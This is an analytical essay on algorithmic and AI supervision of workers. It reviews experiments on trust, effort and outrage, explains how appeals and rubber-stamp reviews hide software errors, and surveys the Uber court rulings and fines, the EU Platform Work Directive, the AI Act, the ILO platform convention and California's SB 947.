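Two online experiments from 2025 reduced supervision to a single decision, with little or no real AI. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling gave people 12 points for each slider they moved to the exact midpoint of a line. In some rounds, anyone who fell short of a minimum earned nothing. Either another participant acting as the manager or an algorithm acting on the manager's behalf decided whether to impose the minimum. The algorithm chose at random, but workers did not know that.

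People worked harder when a human manager imposed the minimum, but not when the algorithm did. In a later game, workers could entrust some of their money to the manager, and those whom the manager had controlled were less likely to hand over any. Control by the algorithm did not damage trust. People seem to take a demand more seriously, and to be more offended by it, when it comes from a person than when it comes from an algorithm.

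*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) compared two ways of awarding bonuses. Each worker had 120 points and chose how many to give up, which represented effort. The manager received double that number, and workers who gave enough received a bonus of 120 points. In the ordinary process, the manager saw the worker's choice before deciding how much was enough. In the automated process, the manager had to set the threshold beforehand, and a program applied it.

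Workers gave about 11 points less under the automated process, apparently because they thought less would do. The threshold they expected was also about 11 points lower under automation, although managers actually set similar thresholds in both cases. The results do not support disrespect as the explanation, even though the manager no longer looked at what the worker had done. Similar shares of workers called the two processes fair (84 and 81 per cent). It also made no significant difference whether the manager had chosen automation or a random draw had imposed it, although only the manager's choice could be a slight.

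### Cooperation, compliance and gaming

These studies use "effort" to mean several things. A picker cooperates willingly if she does useful work that nobody measures, such as reporting a damaged shelf or showing a new colleague where things are. She complies if she meets her rate and stops there. She games the measure if she raises her score without doing the work it is meant to measure, as Amazon's pickers did when they had a friend scan an item for them. A manager who looks only at the rate cannot tell which she is doing.

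Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found signs of this problem. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and offered $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent. Some knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, while others knew that a graduate would. Captions written for ChatGPT were longer, at 251 characters compared with 229, but took less time to write. People pasted text into 20 per cent of the captions written for ChatGPT and 10 per cent of those written for a human, which suggests that more people in the ChatGPT group were getting help from software.

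Almog and colleagues found that, among captions of similar length, both human graders and ChatGPT gave lower marks to those written for ChatGPT. When length was not taken into account, the human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, because the graders rewarded length. So the participants judged by AI wrote more text with less care, and a firm that measured output by the character would have recorded an increase.

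One reason may be that people value another person's approval for its own sake. Participants rated how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, at 4.41 out of 5 when the grader was human and 4.09 when it was ChatGPT. This fits Bankins and colleagues' finding that people feel less respected when good news comes from an AI than when it comes from a manager.

In a field experiment, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, found that better feedback from AI raised employees' productivity, but telling employees that it came from AI lowered their productivity. As with sympathetic messages, this gives firms a reason to conceal the AI. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, argue that whether online workers comply with surveillance, alter it or resist it depends partly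 on whether they think it takes their behaviour out of context. If so, letting workers supply the missing context could reduce resistance, and would be more honest than concealing the AI.

Obedience raises a separate issue because some orders should be refused. In 2024, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott reported four experiments with 1,701 people, who were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This seemed to be partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. On Darwall's account, an order from a person carries a claim to authority that a worker may feel bound to honour, and workers apparently find that claim less convincing from an AI. The AI's weaker authority protects people when a worker is told to mislead a customer, because she should hesitate. It would be dangerous if it also made her ignore a legitimate warning to leave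 a building, but experiments on unethical orders cannot show whether it would.

### Why the results differ

The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. An algorithm has an advantage in handing out pick lists, because the task takes little judgement and workers mainly want it done without favouritism. Judging whether a group has had enough ideas for an amusement park is different, because an observer could see people thinking about or discussing an idea they had not yet written down. One student complained that the AI's message was inaccurate for roughly this reason.

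The severity of the treatment matters too. The rule-based AI in Minecraft gave most people an acceptable grade, while the decision tree denied a bonus to nearly half. The AI on Zoom told everyone they were failing, however well they were doing. An impersonal manner may soften a mild disappointment but do little for someone who has plainly been treated badly.

People also react to what they think somebody meant. Strobel describes an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006) in which most workers did less when a manager imposed a minimum, because they took it as a sign of distrust. She also reports that in a laboratory study by Corgnet (2023), workers generally responded more negatively to dismissal by a human than by an algorithm. Workers cannot easily feel insulted by an algorithm's decision if they believe there is no intention behind it. This would explain why the algorithm in the slider experiment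 did not damage trust, and it fits the relief from judgement that Raveendhran and Fast found.

This protection may not last. Workers who realize that their employer chose the quota can take offence at the employer, and a conversational model with a name and a friendly manner may seem to have intentions. Skarlicki and Folger cite the idea that employees see their supervisor as the organization personified. If workers deal with no supervisor except the company's AI, they may start to see the AI that way.

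These explanations fit the results, but researchers proposed some of them separately, and others emerge only from comparing studies. No experiment has varied task, severity and apparent intention together. More fundamentally, the experiments on surveillance, pay, task assignment and bonuses measured autonomy, fairness or trust, not whether people felt treated with dignity. The link between felt disrespect and lower effort is therefore much better established for human bosses than for AI supervisors.

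### Repeating the pay-cut study with an AI

A company that already had to cut bonuses could repeat Greenberg's study with a conversational AI. It would need dozens of warehouses, because with only one site per condition, local differences could distort the results. A manager would announce the cut at half of the warehouses, and an AI that clearly identified itself as one would announce it at the other half. Within each group, some sites would get a full, sympathetic explanation and the others a brief notice. The size of the cut and the facts would be the same at every site, and the facts would be true.

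Researchers would ask workers how respectfully the company had treated them, then track theft, resignations and output for several months. They would also need to record how often workers did things that don't count towards a quota, such as reporting hazards or helping colleagues, and check whether any rise in output came from real work or from tricks with the scanner. If 10 per cent of workers resigned after a brief notice and 5 per cent after a full explanation, researchers would need about 430 workers in each of the four conditions to detect the difference reliably, and more to allow for differences between sites.

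If the AI's full explanation reduced theft and resignations as much as the manager's did, good conduct would be enough to keep most workers' cooperation. If the explanation worked only when a manager gave it, workers would probably be responding to the manager's time and regret as well as to the reasons. Theft and resignations might also stay low under the AI even after the brief notice, while reports of hazards fell. The company's accounts would then look healthy, and managers might learn only after somebody was hurt that workers had stopped reporting faulty equipment.

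## Whether workers challenge AI decisions and get a hearing

A worker who thinks an AI supervisor has judged her wrongly can appeal, sue, join a campaign or keep quiet. Research on fair treatment supports opposite predictions about what she will do. If disrespect makes people fight back, a curt automatic dismissal should provoke more challenges than a considerate conversation with a manager. But people who fight back are usually angry, and it is hard to stay angry at a program that can't feel malice, so the automatic dismissal could provoke fewer challenges.

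### Anger at a boss and anger at a program

The best evidence for the first prediction comes from *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (2000), for which Lind, Greenberg (who ran the pay-cut study) and colleagues interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. Claims of wrongful termination were most strongly related to how people felt the employer had treated them during the dismissal, and to how much they expected to win. Joel Brockner, a management scholar, reported in Harvard Business Review in 2006 that 17 per cent of interviewees who thought the process very unfair had filed a lawsuit, compared with 1 per cent of those who thought it very fair.

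Someone who has decided to sue has a reason to remember the dismissal as undignified, and a manager with weak grounds for a dismissal may also handle it badly. The gap therefore probably overstates how many lawsuits better treatment would prevent. A driver whom a platform classifies as an independent contractor may have no claim for wrongful termination, however badly it treats her.

Eight studies by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, support the second prediction. In the main test, 770 Americans read about an invented technology company that hired almost no women because its application screening rated women lower than men. Some read that a human resources specialist had done the screening, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. Participants rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were on a scale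 from 0 to 100. Their outrage averaged 73.4 at the specialist's discrimination and 61.1 at the algorithm's. They thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically accounted for the difference.

In another study, people were more outraged by a discriminatory algorithm when they had someone to blame for it. The 783 participants rated their outrage on a scale from 1 to 7. It averaged 5.85 when a man had discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm had. When participants learned about the firm that made the algorithm, the average was 5.83 if the firm was known for hostility to women and 4.96 if it was known for treating them well.

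Workers who are less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination may still be as likely to challenge it. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies and found that they were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The workers wanted the company to apologize, investigate and hire more women about as much in both cases, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. In a third study, people ended up about as angry at a company whose algorithm had discriminated (64.5) as at one whose specialist had (60.2), partly because they already disliked the use of an algorithm.

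The results on legal liability are more worrying for workers. When 225 men rated the company's liability for intentional discrimination, they put it at 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had screened applicants and 67 if a person had. The lower rating for the algorithm may have been legally correct, since the claim required proof of intent. Even so, a woman rejected by the software would have had a harder time persuading these men that the company was liable.

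All these participants were bystanders, and Bigman and colleagues point out that people who suffer the discrimination may react differently. In a large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The drop among women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

This difference may reconcile the two predictions. A courier who has lost her income wants her account back, so she doesn't need to be outraged to appeal. Colleagues, customers and jurors have no such stake, and their support may depend much more on anger. Automated decisions could leave the number of individual appeals unchanged while making it harder to organize a protest. A union could respond by pointing out who chose the software's rules, much as in the study of programmers.

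People also stay silent for reasons other than muted anger. The Minecraft players whom an AI underpaid could not see that others were getting more. Workers can only challenge a decision they know about, and they have little reason to try if they expect nobody to listen.

### What silence hides from the people in charge

Even employers who don't care about respect should care whether workers challenge AI decisions and get a hearing, because the people who oversee an AI supervisor learn of its mistakes largely from the workers it judges. The record behind a wrong decision usually also makes the decision look right. For the picker who sat with a collapsed colleague, the manager's dashboard shows only idle time and a penalty that follows the rule, and only someone who was there can tell the manager why the picker stopped working.

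Suppose a platform's software closes 1,000 drivers' accounts in a year, 100 of them by mistake. Sixty of the wronged drivers appeal. The reviewers judge every appeal correctly, so they restore 60 accounts. The next year the software again closes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them by mistake, but drivers have heard that appealing is a waste of time. Only 10 of the wronged drivers appeal, so the reviewers restore 10 accounts. A director who judged the software by these reversals would think its error rate had fallen from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, when it was 10 per cent in both years.

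Developers can make the problem worse if they train the next version of the software on past decisions and treat all uncontested ones as correct. The software then learns to repeat the mistakes that workers had given up reporting.

Gaming misleads managers in a different way. When Amazon pickers trick the scanner system to get a toilet break, the figures show steady work. A manager who trusts these figures may conclude that people are coping well and raise the target.

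Some people respond to automated control with defiance. *Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions*, a study of bots that moderate online contributions, found that contributors tended to write in a more politically slanted way after a bot had moderated content on subjects they followed. The association was stronger after repeated moderation. Someone who saw only the slanted writing would take it as a reason for more moderation. Similarly, if a warehouse picker slowed down in protest after an unfair warning, her manager could take her lower rate as confirmation that she deserved the warning.

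The study is about political writing, and people who post opinions may be unusually attached to their freedom to do so. But all these responses can mislead an overseer who looks only at the data. An appeal is more useful, if somebody considers it, because the worker adds information the system didn't have.

### The Amsterdam rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases about what such consideration requires. Drivers had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit called Worker Info Exchange brought the appeals on behalf of members of a British drivers' union and a driver in Portugal. Two of the cases mainly concerned how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated ratings or the probability of fraud. The third was about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed.

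Uber had told these four that they had broken its terms by committing fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from the company had personal contact with them or heard their side, and they lost a significant part of their income. They asked for the information behind the accusation so that they could check it.

The court first had to decide whether the drivers were entitled to know how the decision was made. European data protection law gives people a right to useful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The court read this right narrowly, applying it only to decisions that software makes by itself and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Closing a driver's account clearly has a serious effect, so the case depended on whether a person had really been involved in the decision.

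Uber said that its software detected possible fraud and that employees of its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. A lower court had accepted a similar explanation two years earlier. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, that court was satisfied because two members of the risk team had to agree before Uber closed an account.

Uber failed to show the Court of Appeal that the team's work was much more than symbolic. The court looked for evidence that, after an initial warning and a temporary block, a team member would contact the driver and discuss the accusation before deciding whether to close the account permanently. Uber gave no examples of this and no figures on how often it happened.

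A company that relies on human review has to be able to show that the review took place and could have changed the result. Two signatures don't prove either, because two people can approve the same recommendation without questioning it. The judges did not establish that the employees in Kraków were careless, and some may have studied the files closely.

The court then considered how much Uber and Ola had to disclose. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the companies had to tell drivers which factors the software used and, in general terms, how much weight each one had. The explanation had to be enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The judges replied that the companies could protect their secrets by leaving out some details rather than withholding everything.

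For the four drivers, this could mean learning not only that Uber suspected fraud but also, for example, that it suspected them of accepting trips they never meant to complete. A driver who is told only that she is suspected of fraud has to guess what to deny, but she can answer the more specific accusation with her own records or an account of what happened on those trips.

The court refused one driver's request, however, and Metikoš criticizes its narrow reading of the right to information. Under that reading, a worker may get no explanation of the software's part in a decision if a person makes the final choice, even when the software strongly influences it. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020 and granted a request about a decision that was only partly automated. The Dutch reading also gives companies an incentive to add a human reviewer who does slightly more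 than the minimum, which could make their decisions harder to understand and therefore harder to contest.

Even after winning in court, the drivers did not get their answers quickly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied with the April ruling in two drivers' cases. The court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. By then more than two and a half years had passed since the lower court's decision, and the drivers had needed help from a union and a specialist non-profit.

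Workers have increasingly turned to collective action. The non-profit's Dutch foundation has since brought a claim on behalf of a group of drivers. According to Rechtspraak's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, the foundation accuses Uber of using an opaque system to decide unlawfully which rides drivers are offered and how much they earn. Collective action suits decisions that are too small to challenge individually. A driver who loses 50 cents on a fare will not hire a lawyer, and may not know about the loss, but thousands of such fares could justify a lawsuit.

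### Reviewers who only confirm

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority CNIL, attributes the violation to a "complete absence of human intervention" in decisions to temporarily block drivers suspected of fraud and to temporarily or permanently remove drivers with low ratings.

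Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could contest them. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings.

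Even if people reviewed the permanent deactivations, as Uber says, the quality of their review still matters. Outsiders cannot judge it from how often reviewers agree with the software, because a reviewer who confirms 99 of every 100 decisions may be approving them without reading them, or may be carefully checking a system that is rarely wrong.

A firm could test whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by adding 50 accusations it knows to be mistaken to their queue. If they caught 45, their high rate of agreement with the AI on other cases would be reassuring. If they caught five, the firm would know that the review was largely a formality. The firm could also record how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened the evidence, although people may learn to keep a file open for longer without reading it.

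Even diligent reviewers can fail this test if they see only the data the software used. Uber's systems flagged drivers for taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare. A reviewer in another country might study a driver's route for half an hour and still not know that the passenger had asked to stop at a chemist's. The court's interest in whether anyone had spoken to the drivers was therefore about accuracy as well as courtesy. Amazon's warehouse managers could correct errors that nobody could have found in the data, partly because they at least asked pickers about gaps in the record.

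A worker gets a proper hearing only from someone who can both talk with them and change the decision. Under European guidelines, the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change it, according to Metikoš. Uber's early support agents could talk to drivers but not negotiate. A review team that can overrule the software but never talks to drivers doesn't give them a proper hearing either.

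### How often appeals succeed

Counting successful appeals is the obvious way to check whether workers get such hearings, but platforms have published little about successful appeals. Roughly 20 people in Texas told Human Rights Watch that a platform had cleared them, which is too few to show how often appeals succeed.

Better figures would still be easy to misread. In the example of the 1,000 closed accounts, the software was wrong about 10 per cent of drivers. Reviewers restored 60 of the 150 accounts appealed in the first year and 10 of 25 in the second, so 40 per cent of appeals succeeded in both years. A critic who took that success rate for the error rate would think the software was wrong four times as often as it was. A company would also be wrong to cite the steady success rate as proof of a healthy appeals process, because the chance that a wronged driver got her account back fell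 from 60 per cent to 10 per cent.

A low success rate for appeals is equally ambiguous. It could mean that the original decisions were sound, that reviewers were approving them without scrutiny, or that desperate workers were appealing whether or not they had a case. To tell these explanations apart and estimate how many mistakes the appeals process missed, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

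Success rates also don't measure what workers lose while they wait. The case of Lucy M., the courier, would count as a success even though she fell behind on her rent before Favor reinstated her. If a driver normally clears €120 a day, a wrongful three-day suspension costs her €360 unless the platform repays it. Platforms that want credit for their appeals should publish the usual waiting time and whether workers receive back pay, along with the number of closures, appeals and reversals.

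The €360 may also determine whether she appeals at all. A driver who expects to be back at work in three days may decide that arguing isn't worth the effort, especially if she fears the platform will see her as a troublemaker. The platform then never learns that the suspension was a mistake and may count it as fraud prevented.

### Wikipedia's vandalism bot

In one well-documented case, people who objected to an automated system changed how it worked. The system, ClueBot, removes vandalism such as spam and deliberate falsehoods from Wikipedia. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a January 2026 *MIS Quarterly* study of the bot's 2010 rollout. Jason Thatcher, a professor at the school, and four co-authors analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders while the bot awaited approval.

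The bot caught about 70 per cent of the edits identified as vandalism. Editors worried that it could also overrule human contributors and delete honest work. They could not argue with the bot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do. The committee passed their complaints on to the developers, who adjusted the program.

As a result, the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time. A single case without a comparison cannot show how much the objections contributed, since the developers might have improved the bot anyway. But editors had examples of wrongly deleted work that the developers could use, and the developers probably would not have found all of them alone.

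Wikipedia's editors had several advantages over most workers. They had a committee with power over the developers, and as volunteers they could annoy it without risking their wages. They also debated in public, where people with the same complaint could find each other. A courier who thinks an app's decision was unfair usually has only a support form, and can't see whether other couriers have made the same complaint.

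The two sides also had less to disagree about. If a bot deletes only the edits it rates most likely to be vandalism, it removes fewer good-faith edits but leaves more vandalism for people to clean up. Wikipedia's editors deal with both problems, so they can weigh one against the other. In a warehouse, a more lenient rule about idle time benefits the pickers and may cost the owner money. Even a committee that listened well would face that conflict of interest, and much would depend on whether the pickers had any votes on it.

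A bot that is fair at first may not stay fair. In *Regulation of algorithmic errors in digital commons platforms*, Joud, Jullien and Le Gall (2023) examined the main anti-vandalism bot on the French Wikipedia. They concluded that errors and excessive standardization are hard to avoid in the long run, and that this reduces a platform's creativity. A program may mistake a contributor with an unusual but valuable way of writing for a vandal. If she is new, she may leave without complaining because she doesn't know that anyone would listen. Experienced editors know where to object, so a formal appeals process may help them more than it helps the newcomers whom the bot is more likely to misjudge.

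An employer could copy the useful parts of this arrangement by publishing every rule change and anonymized appeals, and by giving an elected group of workers the power to send a faulty rule back to the developers. Even with names removed, pickers in a small team might recognize a colleague from her medical history or family troubles. But published appeals would also show workers whether others had the same problem, which a private reply from a chatbot cannot do, however polite.

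### Consulting workers before the software arrives

Appeals correct decisions after the harm has begun, and usually one at a time. Employers could prevent some of the harm by asking workers about a system before using it. For example, a warehouse picker could tell the designers that training a colleague involves no scanning, so the system shouldn't count that time as idle. That would spare dozens of workers from having to explain it later.

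Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that consulting workers preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. If that holds more widely, employers can't easily argue that giving workers a say makes the software less efficient.

Three firms are too few to show how widely this finding holds. German law gives elected works councils a say over technology that monitors employees, so managers and workers there may have more practice at discussing such technology. A delivery platform whose couriers have never met, and might not be working for it next month, would first have to find out who could speak for them.

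Aloisi and De Stefano call for collective bargaining, not just consultation, because they argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. The German result only partly supports this, because it concerns consultation, after which the employer can do as it likes. One could even cite it against them, since the firms apparently improved jobs without giving workers a veto.

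But a firm that volunteers for an experiment on consulting workers has probably decided to take their answers seriously, which other firms may not do. If consultation mainly benefits workers and leaves productivity unchanged, an employer has no financial reason to offer it, and workers may need bargaining power to be consulted at all. The case for bargaining is strongest where consultation would reveal a problem that is expensive to fix, such as a warehouse picking rate that people cannot sustain without injury.

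### Randomizing real notices

An employer could test the two predictions about protest by varying the wording of real notices. At the many firms where software proposes a penalty and a person confirms it, the employer can truthfully write either "our automated system identified a problem" or "a member of our team reviewed your record." It could randomly choose which sentence opens each warning or notice of a lost bonus, and whether the notice offers a conversation with a named person who can reverse the decision or only a link to the appeals form.

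Every notice would give the same accurate reason, and everyone would keep the right to appeal. Researchers would count appeals, reversals and, for penalties short of dismissal, resignations. Reviewers who had not seen the notices' wording would also check a random sample of all the penalties to estimate how many mistaken ones went unchallenged.

Researchers would need about 1,100 notices with each opening sentence to reliably detect a difference between appeal rates of 25 and 20 per cent. A large platform could send that many in weeks. The more important comparison is among wrongly penalized workers. If one penalty in ten were a mistake, each set of 1,100 notices would include only about 110 sent to these workers. That would be enough to detect a large gap, such as 60 per cent appealing against 40 per cent, but not a small one.

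If wronged workers appealed less when the notice mentioned the automated system, the more likely reason would be that they felt less angry, and firms could not treat a fall in complaints after automation as good news. If they appealed more, the impersonal wording probably offended them or made them doubt the decision. A short questionnaire about anger and respect could help separate these reasons, although asking workers how angry they are might prompt some to appeal.

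Offering workers a conversation would show whether the prospect of a hearing matters more than who or what made the decision. The offer might lead to more appeals at first and fewer resignations later, as workers learned that somebody would listen. The worst result for the firm would be fewer appeals and more resignations after the impersonal notices, because workers who knew about the software's mistakes would be leaving without reporting them.

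## The rules AI supervisors should follow

When a warehouse picker gets an unfair automated warning, the fault may lie in what her employer chose to measure and punish, in how the system worded the message, or in how the developer built the system. Employers, systems and developers need separate rules because rewording a message does not lower the quota, and an insulting message is wrong even when the quota is reasonable.

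The power view mainly supports rules for employers, because they set the pace, the pay and the penalties. The view that only a person can respect a worker supports one of these rules in particular, which requires a person to decide on dismissals and answer for them. Rules about how a system addresses workers follow from the conduct view, as do most rules for developers, because developers affect workers only through what the system does.

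### Platform workers in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive has the most detailed legal rules on AI supervisors. It applies to platforms that organize paid work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees, according to the text on EUR-Lex.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) was still urging them to do so. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so couriers in countries that missed the deadline may have to wait for its protection.

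The directive restricts the data that platforms' automated systems may use. They may not process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, read private conversations, or collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work. They may not predict whether she will join a union or take collective action, or infer traits such as her health, religion or ethnic origin. A conversational supervisor that labelled a courier's messages "angry" would seem to break the rule on emotional data, even if it did so only to choose a gentler reply. The directive also forbids identifying someone by searching a database of faces. It appears to allow the selfie checks that locked some Uber drivers out, since these compare a driver with her own stored photograph.

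By her first working day, a worker must receive a plain written description of the systems that affect her, including the main factors behind automated decisions, their relative importance, and the grounds for closing an account. Rahman's freelancers, who could not work out why their scores changed, would have learned a lot from such a document, but not when a particular decision had harmed them. In *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, Wang (2026) describes freelancers who stay on a marketplace for months while invitations from clients dwindle, and asks whether workers will see harmful ranking decisions clearly enough to challenge them. The directive gives such a freelancer a right to an explanation if she asks, but she has to suspect a problem before she knows to ask.

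A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection matters because reviewers who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to accept the system's decisions.

The directive's right to an explanation covers decisions that software "supported" as well as those it made alone. This closes a gap left by the Amsterdam ruling against Uber, which let a company avoid explaining its software by having a person make the final choice. But the directive does not expressly require that person to hear the worker before deciding. It gives the worker a contact person to discuss the decision with after the platform has made it.

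For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or compensate her if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction can therefore pass before the reply is due. A driver who asks for a review on the fifth day might not get an answer until the nineteenth, five days after the platform should have corrected its mistake. A separate article entitles her to compensation for violations of her rights, but she may have to go through a legal dispute to recover her lost pay.

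Platforms must not retaliate against people who complain. If a driver presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Fines for breaking the rules on algorithms can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is the maximum under EU data protection law.

The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health, but this rule protects only people who have, or legally count as having, an employment relationship. The right to consultation before a platform introduces or substantially changes a system is limited in the same way. A self-employed courier is therefore entitled to a clear explanation of why she was too slow, but not to protection from undue pressure to work faster.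 To get that protection, she would first have to establish that she is an employee. The directive makes this easier by presuming employment where the facts show direction and control, and by requiring the platform to prove otherwise.

It also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives. This could matter as much as any right to an explanation, because couriers could then compare their cases.

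### Other workers in the EU

Most people with an AI supervisor work outside platform companies. A 2025 OECD survey covered 6,047 managers in six countries. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, 79 per cent of the managers in the European countries worked in firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 90 per cent in the United States. Stan (2026) reports a much larger gap for punishment in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, with 67 per cent of US firms using software to sanction workers, compared with 4 per cent in Europe. Stan attributes this gap to the law, which is plausible, but a survey cannot separate the law's effect from that of unions or management habits.

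Workers supervised by AI have some protection under a general EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a company relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Wolters Kluwer points out that a company may escape Article 22 by involving a person, even if the software's recommendation strongly influenced the result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it.

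The AI Act classifies several kinds of AI system used at work as high-risk, including those that monitor performance, allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or influence dismissals. Employers who use such a system must tell workers beforehand and have competent people oversee it. Workers can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that seriously affects them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for employment systems, so workers may not yet be able to rely on them.

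The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it probably does not stop an employer from analysing the mood of typed messages. The Platform Work Directive's ban is not limited to biometric data.

Stan also found that most of the tools in the OECD survey are not AI. A program that flags every gap of more than 15 minutes between scans needs only a clock and a rule that somebody wrote, so the AI Act may not cover it, even though it can affect a picker as much as a sophisticated model would.

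A European warehouse picker may not be protected by any of the three laws. She does not work for a platform, the program that flags her may not count as AI, and a first warning may not be serious enough for Article 22. National labour law or an agreement between her employer and a union may help her. But she could still have a weaker right to an explanation than a courier who works for a platform.

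The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could fill this gap. The Commission had not yet proposed it at the end of November 2026. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to give workers in every sector the right to know which systems are used to evaluate them and by what criteria. They also want it to make employers assess risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems, and remain responsible for software they buy. Without that last rule, a warehouse and its software vendor could each blame the other for a bad threshold.

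### The 2026 platform work convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026) is weaker than the EU directive. Its final text lets workers ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them. They can also request a review, "as appropriate", if a platform withholds pay or closes their account. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in this process, but the convention does not require a person to make the original decision, and it sets no deadline beyond "without unreasonable delay". A government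 could comply by requiring thorough hearings or a review that is little more than a formality.

The treaty will take effect a year after two countries ratify it, and only for countries that ratify it. *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026), a legal analysis, acknowledges significant compromises but sees the treaty as a foundation for national laws, bargaining and lawsuits. The treaty could matter most where couriers now have no right to an explanation. It also requires governments to protect platform workers from violence and harassment by customers, a source of disrespect that rules about software's conduct would not cover.

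### California's No Robo Bosses Act

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill on automated discipline and dismissal, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). State senator Jerry McNerney introduced a successor in February 2026, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. McNerney's office described it as the first law of its kind in the United States.

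The enacted text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate its output. Employers may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must give the employee a notice that software was the main basis for the decision, with contact details for a person who can tell her more. She can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used, but the law gives her no right to appeal.

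The reviewer may corroborate the software's output with "data that was collected or used to produce" it. If the software reports that a picker was idle for 38 minutes, the reviewer can confirm this from the scanner log the software used, without finding out what she was doing. The law allows the reviewer to interview witnesses but does not require it.

An earlier version of SB 947 would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages, replaced "worker" with "employee", and dropped deactivation from the main duties. The law will therefore probably do little for drivers whom platforms classify as contractors. Public officials can enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

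SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares California's law with a dispute over Amazon. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told US labour officials that its system generated productivity warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said supervisors could override the process. The comparison is a little unfair to California, which requires somebody to act before a dismissal, whereas Amazon's supervisors might never use their power to override. But neither arrangement changes the quota or the tracking.

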